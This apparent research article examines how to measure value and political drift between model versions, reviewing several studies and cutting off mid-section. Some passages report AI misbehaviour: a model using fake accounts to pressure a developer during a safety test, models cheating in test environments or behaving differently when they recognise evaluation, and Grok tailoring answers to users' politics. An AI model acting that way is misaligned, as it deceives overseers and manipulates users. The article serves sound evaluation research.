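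Longer answers tend to mention more values. Suppose each paragraph of advice has a 10 percent chance of mentioning fairness. A three-paragraph answer will mention it 27 percent of the time and a six-paragraph answer 47 percent of the time. A judge that marks fairness as present or absent would report a large rise, even though the chance per paragraph hasn't changed. The same would happen with most other values, so a rise in nearly all of them at once is a reason to check whether the answers got longer.

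Researchers can control for answer length by asking both versions for answers of about 150 words, or by comparing answers that happen to be of similar length. But if the new version writes longer answers because it adds safety warnings, the extra length is the change in caution, and either method would hide it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 leaned further toward both caution and depth than Opus 4.6 did. A model that explains more has more space for warnings, so the shift toward depth could account for some of the shift toward caution. The only way to tell is to read what the additional paragraphs contain.

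### Format, and the dispute over GPT-4

The study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou attracted attention mainly because it seemed to confirm complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse. They gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions, and the share of answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. They also asked both versions whether various numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent.

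The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The June version had put its code inside formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. The test submitted the whole answer, including the marks, and the answer failed. Rescoring the answers without the marks put the June version ahead, 70 percent to 52. The prompt had asked for only code, so the June version did follow instructions less well. That could break a customer's software, but it isn't a decline in programming ability.

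The problem with the other test was that all its numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't, and concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime." On a test made only of primes, the March version therefore got almost full marks and the June version almost none. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent. Always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent on an evenly balanced test. The choice of numbers explains the near-total collapse in the first result, but it doesn't rule out a real decline.

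A new version can score differently on a value test because its answer format or its tendency to agree has changed. A program that looks for "B" may miss the answer when a new version starts writing "Option B, with reservations," which affects the results in the same way as a refusal. If "yes" always means support for welfare spending, a more agreeable model will look more generous. Reversing half the questions, so that "yes" means opposition, corrects for this. If the only change is that a version agrees 60 percent of the time instead of 50, its measured support will be 60 percent on the original questions and 40 percent on the reversed ones, and the average will stay at 50.

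The format of an answer can affect its content, so cleaning up the format afterward isn't always enough. Kaplan describes a study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers twice as often when prompted to answer in a structured data format. If a new version will be used mainly through software that requires such a format, researchers should test the old and new versions both in that format and in ordinary prose.

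A model that appears to follow a value may also be following a writing style. A comment on the LessWrong post *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors* describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues. Their training data paired each value with a style, so that kindness always came in formal language and fairness in casual language. They then swapped the styles to see which one the models had learned to follow. On average, nine models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, even though they could identify it correctly when told which option embodied which value. If a test had kept the original pairings, those models would have appeared to have learned kindness.

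*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tries to deal with style by having a judge score separately how closely an answer's behavior fits a value and how far the answer endorses it. This may help distinguish endorsement from imitation, but the same judge gives both scores from the same text, so a change in style could still move both. Rewriting the old answers in the new style is a more direct test.

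### Better understanding of the question

Newer models are usually better at understanding questions, and this can look like a change in values. Kaplan's self-interest questions ask what the model itself would do, but some replies treated them as questions about the user's situation. The judge still sorted those replies into categories meant for the model's own behavior. A new version that understood the question would get a different score, but the old score never measured the earlier version's willingness to take extra resources.

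When Kaplan excluded such replies, the main findings held, but three marginal ones did not. One was an apparent 5-point improvement in Qwen, with reasoning off, after training on correct medical advice. A few misread questions can distort small shifts most easily.

If a newer version answers differently because it understands the questions better, the shift should be largest on questions that are easy to misunderstand. A large shift on questions with double negatives or long scenarios, with none on short, plain ones, makes comprehension the more likely explanation. Researchers can also ask each version, in a separate conversation, to restate the question or answer a factual question about the scenario, such as who would pay under the proposed policy. They can then compare values only on the questions that both versions understood. It is better still to rewrite the confusing questions and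 have both versions answer the new wording.

A new model may give better advice because it understands a situation better, even if its values haven't changed. For example, an old model might approve of a landlord's plan because it missed that a tenant would lose her home. The new model might catch this and object, while giving tenants' interests the same weight as before. To tell whether understanding or values changed, researchers can state the consequence in the prompt. If the old model then objects too, it had approved the plan because it missed that fact.

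### Tests that enter training

If a public test enters a new model's training, by accident or as a target, the score can improve without much change in what the model writes for users. A private set of questions shows how much of the gain comes from this exposure. Suppose a new version scores 9 points higher for honesty on a public test, but only 2 points higher on a private one. The estimate is then

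effect of exposure = public change − private change = 9 − 2 = 7 points

This comparison works only if the public and private questions are otherwise alike. The safest way to ensure that is to write all the questions first, choose half at random and publish only those. Both changes have a margin of error, so the 7-point difference between them is less certain than either change alone. Private questions can also leak if the provider trains on its logs, and any used for years need replacing.

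A private set of test questions can't detect training aimed at the whole style of the test. Kaplan recounts an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Additional safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers on chat tests look aligned, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. New chat questions would probably have missed this, even if they were secret. The chat scores correctly showed that the model gave better answers in chat, but evaluators would have been wrong to conclude that its conduct had improved everywhere. They can avoid this mistake by including tasks that don't resemble the safety training.

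A model's test scores may change even if the questions never leak into its training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests, without writing anything about being tested. Published descriptions of real tests might have a similar effect on models trained on them.

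### Newer training text

A newer model has usually read more recent news, so it may give different advice because the facts have changed. Suppose the old version's training text ends while inflation is at 8 percent, and the new version's ends after it has fallen to 2 percent. Researchers ask both whether the central bank should cut interest rates, which would help people looking for work but could push prices up. These are invented figures for the share of answers in favor of a cut:

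| Prompt | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No facts given | 30% | 65% |
| Inflation is 8 percent | 28% | 30% |
| Inflation is 2 percent | 66% | 68% |

Nearly all of the 35-point difference in the first row comes from the two versions' different assumptions about inflation, because the other two rows show that both respond to the same facts in almost the same way. The first row alone makes the new version appear to give much more weight to jobs than to prices. If the new version had favored a cut even at 8 percent, that would be evidence that it gives jobs more weight.

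Differences in training data between versions most affect questions about current leaders, wars and prices. In Vasilyev's study, chatbots judged the long-term effects of presidents' actions, and a newer model's training data may cover consequences that came too late for an older model's. It helps to include questions that don't depend on the news, and to invent a country and describe its situation in full, since neither version can have other information about it. A short factual question at the end will show whether a model used the facts in the prompt or those from its training.

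Stating the facts removes only the part of the shift caused by new facts. Newer text also contains new arguments and changed opinions. Training a model on these may cause value drift, in which the model weighs the same facts differently.

### Evaluation awareness

All these checks assume that a model's answers in a test resemble its answers to users. This is less certain when the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

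A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test, writing that it is a test and acting on that recognition, which don't always occur together. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, although it examined the change in behavior in depth for just one model.

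Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice by the model. During behavioral audits, an automated investigator examined the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness had this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema rightly objects that these figures don't show how the choices changed or by how much. A rise from 32 to 43 percent could make newer models look much safer, slightly safer or even less safe.

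Experiments on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior have produced conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the effect on the models' answers as small at most. Aranguri and Bloom found that such awareness raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety test. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representations of being tested. This changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model.

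The disagreement may arise partly because a model can still recognize a test after the sentence "This looks like a test" is deleted from its reasoning, and partly because the models differ. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. In almost all the models tested, the note greatly reduced the bias that their values introduced into their answers. The paper argues that hidden awareness of being tested was unlikely to explain the original bias, since a model that already knew it was in a test should have ignored the note. This conclusion is too strong, because a model may only have suspected that it was in a test. The note could also have worked as a hint to be careful.

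A small experiment shows how a model's awareness of being tested could distort a comparison of versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
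|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than the older model in both conditions, but the improvement was twice as large when the prompt included a line mentioning a benchmark. Someone who tested only with that line would have overestimated how much better Fable 5.2 behaves without it. The post calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial environment. A useful control would be an equally long line unrelated to testing.

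After Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer during an AISI test, newer Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Test scores alone can't settle the question, because either one would produce the same improvement.

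Kaplan looked for this problem in the study of fine-tuned models and found no sign of it. Two judges rated how much the questions resembled a test, giving them an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, but nearly all the questions looked like tests, so this comparison had little chance of finding an effect. Kaplan got better evidence by putting 100 examples of harmful medical advice into the prompt of the unmodified Qwen. The model then mentioned being tested on 75 percent of the questions, up from between 11 and 15 percent, and its self-interest score barely moved. But that score was already near the top of the scale, so it could not have risen much.

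Researchers should start by counting how often each version mentions being tested. If the rate is 10 percent for the old version and 90 percent for the new one, awareness of the test is a serious rival explanation for any difference between them. Equal rates don't rule it out, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and two versions may react to a test differently. Comparing a version's answers that mention a test with its other answers is also a poor way to measure the effect of awareness, since the prompts that look most like tests are often the most dangerous ones and would draw more refusals anyway.

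With open weights, researchers can try to directly change a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that other researchers had trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering the model's internal state toward ordinary use made it add fewer hints. This shows that steering can work on a deliberately trained habit. It is less clear that it would work on one that arose by itself, and outsiders can't use it on closed models.

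For closed models, the best check is to present the same problem in a test-like prompt and a natural one. The test-like prompt might describe a nurse, a forged signature and a choice between loyalty and honesty. The natural one could be a rambling message from someone who has just found the signature and wants help writing to a colleague. Opening messages from real conversations are even better, because they contain the typos and irrelevant details that invented prompts often lack. Both versions of the model should answer both kinds of prompt. A shift that appears with both kinds is unlikely to come from recognizing a test, unless the new version recognizes the natural prompts as tests too. If the shift appears only with the test-like prompts, researchers should claim only that they have learned how the new version behaves when it is being tested.

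## What comparisons of released models have found

In March 2025, a news report said that ChatGPT was shifting to the political right. It described "Turning right"?, a paper in which Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu used a quiz to compare versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later work partly supports the finding, although some of it uses the same quiz. Other researchers have compared models' answers about elections, moral judgments and general values, and some of their results seem to contradict one another.

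### ChatGPT and the Political Compass

Liu and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements on subjects such as globalization and abortion. Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree, with no neutral option. The quiz gives two scores from −10 to 10, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the researchers collected 3,000 responses from each model through three accounts, at the default randomness setting. The models consistently scored as left-wing and libertarian, but the newer versions were further to the right.

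With that many repeats, random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the shift. Liu and colleagues also concluded that the shift was not directly linked to changes in the training datasets, but they had little basis for this because OpenAI doesn't publish those datasets.

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the quiz 100 times on each of two snapshots from March 2023. The economic score went from −6.59 for GPT-3.5 to −5.40 for GPT-4, and the social score from −6.07 to −4.73. A random run of GPT-4 would land to the right of a random run of GPT-3.5 about 91 percent of the time, yet Weber and colleagues call the difference negligible. Both descriptions are fair, because the gap is modest but each model's scores varied so little between runs that it still stands out. All the runs used the same 62 statements, so the tiny p-values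 show that the models differ on this quiz but don't establish that they would differ on another one.

The two models agreed with the statements equally often, about 37 percent of the time. They differed in how strongly they did so. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 31 percent of its answers, and GPT-4 for only 3 percent. If a strong answer counts as 2 and a mild one as 1, the average strength of an answer is

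GPT-3.5: 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 1.31

GPT-4: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03

which is a fall of 21 percent. The actual scores moved toward zero by 18 percent on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social one. A model that stayed on the same side of every statement but stopped saying "strongly" would therefore have moved about as far to the right as GPT-4 did.

This rough calculation assumes that every statement counts equally. The percentages come from 500 tests per model, which probably include 400 in which the model played an assigned political role. The totals could also be equal because answers that switched sides in one direction cancelled out those that switched in the other. Anyone with the saved answers could check the calculation by deleting the word "strongly" from both sets and scoring them again.

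Weber and colleagues also gave both models a personality questionnaire, on which GPT-4 never chose the strongest options. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, as one would expect from milder answers. But its neuroticism score was 67 percent, compared with 47 percent for GPT-3.5, which suggests that some answers had also changed direction.

Several of the same researchers later extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) specified each version by its dated name, varied the wording of the prompts and collected 4,000 answers. The newer models again appeared less left-leaning, so the earlier result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one snapshot or one prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether the models changed sides on any issue or only became more guarded.

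All three of these comparisons also depend on how accurately GPT-3.5 was measured, since they start from it. *Only a Little to the Left* tested eleven models with a measure grounded in political theory and classified the stances in 88,110 responses. It reports that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. If that test made GPT-3.5 look further left than it was, its successors would appear to have moved right even if their stances on policy were the same.

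### Thirty-six weeks of political questions

*Changing Tunes*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered political questions every week for 36 weeks. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 topics, drawing on real changes in regulation. The answers were generally neutral. Over time they became more hedged and drifted slightly to the right, with larger shifts for some topics and models.

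More hedging alone can produce a rightward drift if the answers lean left to begin with. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers lean left, 10 percent lean right and 60 percent are neutral, a gap of 20 points between left and right. If a fifth of the answers on each side then turn neutral, the shares become 24, 8 and 68 percent, and the gap shrinks to 16 points. The average has moved 4 points to the right, but left-leaning answers still outnumber right-leaning ones three to one.

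Newer training text could also have contributed, because the questions came from real changes in regulation. A newer model may have been trained on reports of a tariff taking effect and of what happened to prices afterward.

The weekly schedule is useful because the weeks between releases serve as a null test. Answers from a fixed version should vary only by noise in those weeks, then jump when a new version replaces it. *Changing Tunes* reports that the shifts often coincided with new releases, as one would expect if new versions caused them. But if a company released two new models during the study, the researchers had only two version changes to learn from, however many weekly answers they collected.

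A small average shift can also hide large shifts on a few questions. Vasilyev had chatbots score presidential actions for a month. For most of the chatbots, the scores of a quarter of the actions differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points after 25 days, while the median difference was somewhat smaller than the average. For a test with 200 questions, the shift on each question is worth publishing.

### Sudden changes during the 2024 election

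For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process, and put each one in 22 forms, such as one starting with "I am a Democrat". To follow changes over time, they converted each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance means the answers have changed, but doesn't show in which political direction.

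The method detected a known version change. The team accessed GPT-4o through an alias, which OpenAI redirected from the May version to the August version around October 2. GPT-4o's answers shifted at that point, and no other model's did.

Several Claude and GPT models showed a jump on September 3, and Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause. They had fixed Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to dated snapshots, so the weights should not have changed. They also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they were probably editing their own program. An accidental change to the program is a more likely cause than two companies updating their models at the same time. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no jump, which counts slightly against this explanation, but its answers varied so much from day to day that a small jump would have been hard to see.

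A limit on answer length probably caused another apparent change. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and models with web search often used up the limit restating the question before answering it. In mid-October, GPT-4o with web search seemed to shift on every kind of question, and the number of incomplete answers rose at about the same time.

Many of the real differences in wording were slight. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42 percent of voters would view Kamala Harris favorably and wrote that this reflected "a net unfavorable rating." A day later it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception." Cen and colleagues suggest that this change may indicate a new view of how likable Harris was, but it could equally be another phrasing of the same forecast. To find out, someone would have to score the answers for favorability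 without seeing the dates.

Cen and colleagues came closer to measuring opinions when they asked models which candidate was the most "competent," "compassionate" and so on. They used GPT-4o mini to score how well each answer matched Joe Biden, Harris and Donald Trump, then rescaled the three scores to add up to 100. After Harris became the Democratic nominee in August, Biden's share fell for almost every trait. Most of what he lost on "compassionate" and "popular" went to Harris, while most of the loss on "competent" and "trustworthy" went to Trump.

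Trump's share for competence may have risen only because another politician's score fell, since the three shares must add up to 100 percent. If the original scores are 0.4 for Biden, 0.3 for Harris and 0.3 for Trump, and Biden's drops to 0.2 while the others stay the same, Trump's share rises from 30 to 37.5 percent even though the models associate him with competence as much as before. The researchers also left out answers that named nobody or expressed uncertainty, which made up more than 40 percent of the total score for every trait.

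### Grok, and models that stop answering

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a late 2025 test of whether companies had made their models more conservative to suit the Trump administration. The researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, asked every question three times in new chats, and kept the most frequent answer. They compared the results with those David Rozado published in 2024, using the same prompt, and found no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots other than Grok.

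Grok's result depended on the quiz. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal." *The New York Times* provided better evidence of a change by putting the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions of Grok. According to Brookings, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions.

At least one change was deliberate. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings attributes the shift mostly to fine-tuning, but a company can also change an answer overnight by editing the system prompt, and someone testing the chat product can't tell which of the two caused the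 change.

The finding of little change elsewhere also leaves out a large change in how often Claude answered. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, with added context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often, and when it did pick an option, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary. Gemini refused throughout. Refusals produce no score to compare, so they are not evidence that a model's politics stayed the same. For users who want an opinion, Claude changed more than a model whose quiz score moved by a point or two.

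Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, treats refusals as part of the result. In each conversation, a scripted user gradually reveals a view on abortion, asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. There are five kinds of user, with views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each kind with Grok 3 in February 2026 and again with Grok 4.3 in July. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

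Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar overall averages, 5.10 and 4.72, when every refusal was counted as a 5, but their answers differed greatly when they took a position. In those answers, Grok 3 mostly agreed with the user, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberal users, with averages between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with strongly conservative users, averaging 0.83.

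The versions also differed in which users they gave a position to. When the user pressed for the second time, Grok 3 gave a position to 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones, while Grok 4.3 gave one to 62 percent of moderate conservatives and 32 percent of strong conservatives.

Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, Grok's answers stopped agreeing with liberal users and continued to lean toward conservative ones. Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans significantly more conservative. That describes what liberal users would notice, but moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3, with an average of 3.58 compared with 1.9 from Grok 3.

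The shift for liberal users is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and both versions were tested with the same scripts and judge. Some of the other averages are much less certain. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8 percent of its answers until the user pressed a second time, and it took one in only two of its answers to strongly conservative users. The people who got an answer from one version may also differ from those who got one from the other. Timoneda did not repeat the February test to see how much Grok 3 varied, and nobody can now because the model is no longer available.

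An ordinary list of questions would probably have missed the change, because Grok 4.3 refused to take a position on abortion 98 percent of the time when a user had revealed no political views. Other assistants also adapt to their users. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. If more conservatives began using it, its average answer would therefore become more conservative without any new training.

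### Moral judgments

Studies of moral judgment often use vignettes, short scenarios in which someone breaks a single kind of moral rule. A vignette testing fairness might describe a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and one testing loyalty might describe an employee joking with competitors about how badly the company did last year. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

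On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis also found that for almost all companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

This is weaker evidence of drift than it may seem, because the models differ in size as well as age. The sample includes Llama 3.1 in two sizes that Meta released together, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is newer than the large Claude 3 Opus. If bigger models give different ratings from smaller ones, a company's newest model could differ from its last one simply because it is bigger. The trend also comes from a chart that reduces each model's ratings of the vignettes to two dimensions. Kirgis doesn't estimate how far apart two runs of the same model would be on that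 chart, and no company has more than six models on it.

The scoring differed between companies as well. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, the score came from the probabilities of the three likeliest ratings:

score = Σ rating × probability

The formula doesn't adjust for the probability a model gives to other ratings. If a model gives a 50 percent chance to a rating of 3, and 20 percent each to 2 and 4, the formula yields 2.7, although the weighted average of those three ratings is 3. The error is usually small, since three options cover most of a five-point scale. The error would also make every kind of violation look less serious, so it can't explain why the models were harsher than people about care and more lenient about loyalty.

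*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) used 90 vignettes from the same collection and found mostly stable moral profiles. This doesn't contradict Kirgis, because the study tested one version of each of six chatbots, five times within five hours, and so measured how consistently an unchanged model responds.

Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, compares the differences between vignettes with the differences between repeats:

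ICC = variance between vignettes / (variance between vignettes + variance between repeats)

A consistency score of 1 means that a model gives each vignette the same rating every time, and a score near 0 means that its repeated ratings of one vignette differ as much as its ratings of different vignettes. GPT-4 scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.51. On loyalty alone, Gemini scored 0.05.

Gemini's low ICC for loyalty could have two causes, so it doesn't necessarily cast doubt on Kirgis's largest finding. Gemini may have rated the loyalty vignettes almost at random. Or it may have given them all similar ratings for wrongness, so that tiny fluctuations changed their order while the average for loyalty stayed steady. Researchers studying drift need to know how much that average varied across the five rounds, which the ICC doesn't show.

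The prompt and the use of a single conversation may also have made the chatbots look more stable than they usually are. Before the first vignette, Oliver and colleagues told each chatbot that its responses should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning. Each chatbot then rated all 90 vignettes in one conversation, so it could match its earlier ratings. Kirgis gave no such instruction and sent each vignette as a separate request.

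### Whether GPT models are converging

For *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, mapped the answers onto Schwartz's ten values, and compared them with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They conclude that successive models from the same family express an increasingly compact core of values, most clearly in the line from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

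The paper's own figures for how widely each model's answers scatter don't show this for the more recent GPT models.

- GPT-3.5 Turbo: 0.099
- GPT-4o: 0.116
- GPT-4.1: 0.080
- GPT-5: 0.150

GPT-5's answers are spread about 50 percent more widely than GPT-3.5's. The convergence may therefore come mainly from the comparison with GPT-2, a base model from 2019. Post-training probably makes answers more uniform, but each new assistant isn't necessarily more uniform than the last.

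The charts may have added to the impression of a tight core. Zhang, Chen and colleagues plotted human and model values together by reducing ten dimensions to two with a technique called UMAP. UMAP is good at keeping similar items close together, but the size of a cluster in its charts is a poor guide to how spread out the original data are. The paper describes the closed models as the most tightly packed, but their average scatter is 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest scatter in the table, at 0.480.

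More scatter isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that adjusts its priorities to the situation will give more scattered answers than one that answers the same way everywhere. The queries covered 625 scenarios, some of which put the model under social or economic pressure. To tell adjustment apart from randomness, researchers would have to compare the scatter across scenarios with the scatter when they repeat the same scenario.

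### Why the results disagree

| Study | Versions compared | Texts and scoring | Repeats | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, as told by Hedrih | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Political Compass | 3,000 responses per model | Moved right, still left of center |
| Weber and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March 2023 | Political Compass | 100 runs per model | Slightly less left-wing |
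| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Questionnaires in several wordings | 4,000 answers in all | Less left-wing |
| *Changing Tunes* | Models from three companies | 200 questions, left–right scale | Weekly for 36 weeks | Small move right, more hedging |
| Cen and colleagues | 12 models during 2024 | Election questions, embedding distance | Almost daily for 16 weeks | Sudden changes, direction not measured |
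| Brookings | Chatbots of late 2025, against results published in 2024 | Two political quizzes | 3 per question | Little change except in Grok |
| Timoneda | Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Conversations on abortion, one judge | 50 per kind of user | Stopped agreeing with liberals |
| Kirgis | 21 models | 116 moral vignettes, rated 0 to 4 | 10, or token probabilities | Capable models further from people |
| Oliver and colleagues | One version each of six chatbots | 90 moral vignettes, rated 0 to 4 | 5 in five hours | Mostly stable |
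| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 106 models | Survey questions on ten values | 150,000 queries per model | Convergence within families |

Brookings found little change in ChatGPT, while three other studies found that OpenAI's models had moved to the right. These results are compatible because Brookings was looking for a meaningful move toward conservative answers, and it found that mainstream chatbots still leaned left. A model that shifted from −6.59 to −5.40, like the one Weber and colleagues measured, would still lean left.

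Keeping only the most frequent of three answers also hides gradual shifts. Suppose a model used to agree with a statement 90 percent of the time and now agrees 60 percent of the time, disagreeing otherwise. The majority of three answers will still be "agree" in about 65 percent of tests (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so this method would usually show no change.

The conflict between the results of the political quizzes and the moral vignettes is harder to resolve. On the Political Compass, OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 moved to the right. In Kirgis's study, OpenAI's later models were further from the American average than GPT-3.5 was, and moves away from that average were generally toward more weight on care and fairness and less on loyalty and authority. In people, that pattern is associated with liberal politics. Both kinds of study include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and some form of GPT-4, so the choice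 of versions can't fully explain the conflict.

The difference more likely comes from the questions and the scoring. On the quiz, strong agreement with policy statements moves a model's score away from the center, so a model that becomes more guarded scores closer to the center. In the vignettes, the model judges how wrong a private person's behavior is, which is less partisan and gives it less reason to be guarded. A model could therefore become more reserved about taxes and abortion while judging disloyal employees more leniently. Aksoy and colleagues found a similar split within one study, where newer GPT models had less left-leaning political scores but still gave personality answers typical of progressives.

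Kirgis also disagrees with Zhang, Chen and colleagues about whether newer models are less like people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no steady trend in the distance from the average person, which was 1.079 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.952 for GPT-4o, 1.027 for GPT-4.1 and 0.974 for GPT-5. The two studies used different questions, and Kirgis compared models with Americans, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared them with people in many countries. A model that came to put less weight on authority could move away from the average American and, depending on its other values, closer to or further from the average in the global survey.

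These explanations can be tested until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Someone could give those two models and a current one the quiz, the vignettes and the values survey in the same week, repeating each test enough times to measure its noise. If the quiz showed a shift to the right and the vignettes a shift to the left between the same dated versions, the disagreement would have to come from the tests.

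## What fine-tuning experiments show about causes

If GPT-4.1 and a current OpenAI model gave clearly different answers on every test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which part of the training was responsible, because the company changed many things between the two models and published few of them. In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers train two copies of one model identically except for one thing, such as the examples or the training method. If the copies then differ by more than the noise floor, and by more than two training runs on the same data do, that one thing caused the difference.

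These experiments also test whether a measure can detect a real change. A null test shows that a measure stays near zero when nothing has changed, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would also pass. Training a copy on bad medical advice creates a change that a measure of harmful tendencies should detect. If the measure detects nothing, researchers can ask the copy new medical questions to check whether it learned to give bad advice. If it did, either the change stayed within medicine or the measure failed to detect it.

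### Two datasets and the same base models

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They trained one copy of each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that a language model wrote. At regular checkpoints, they measured every copy's stances with their 550 questions on 11 topics.

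After fine-tuning on WildChat, the smallest Llama's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, that probability rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Nearly all of the WildChat increase occurred in the first 9 percent of training steps. Training went through the data three times, so the model had seen about a quarter of the conversations by then.

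Base models are bad at answering questions, so part of an early jump could come from the model learning to answer. But the copy trained on Alpaca also learned to answer and did not become more neutral, so the difference between the copies has to come from the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's habit of refusing or staying neutral, which is plausible, but WildChat and Alpaca differ in other ways too. For example, if training on WildChat also made the model's answers longer, the test's 256-token limit would have cut off more of the conclusions, and an answer without its conclusion can look neutral.

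*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which used different questions, also found that post-training drastically changed the values OLMo 2 expressed. It tests models on conflicts between social roles and sorts their reasons by Schwartz's values. The base version of OLMo 2 favored universalism in most areas of life (84 percent in the society category), while other models typically favored benevolence.

### Preference pairs with and without a contrast in values

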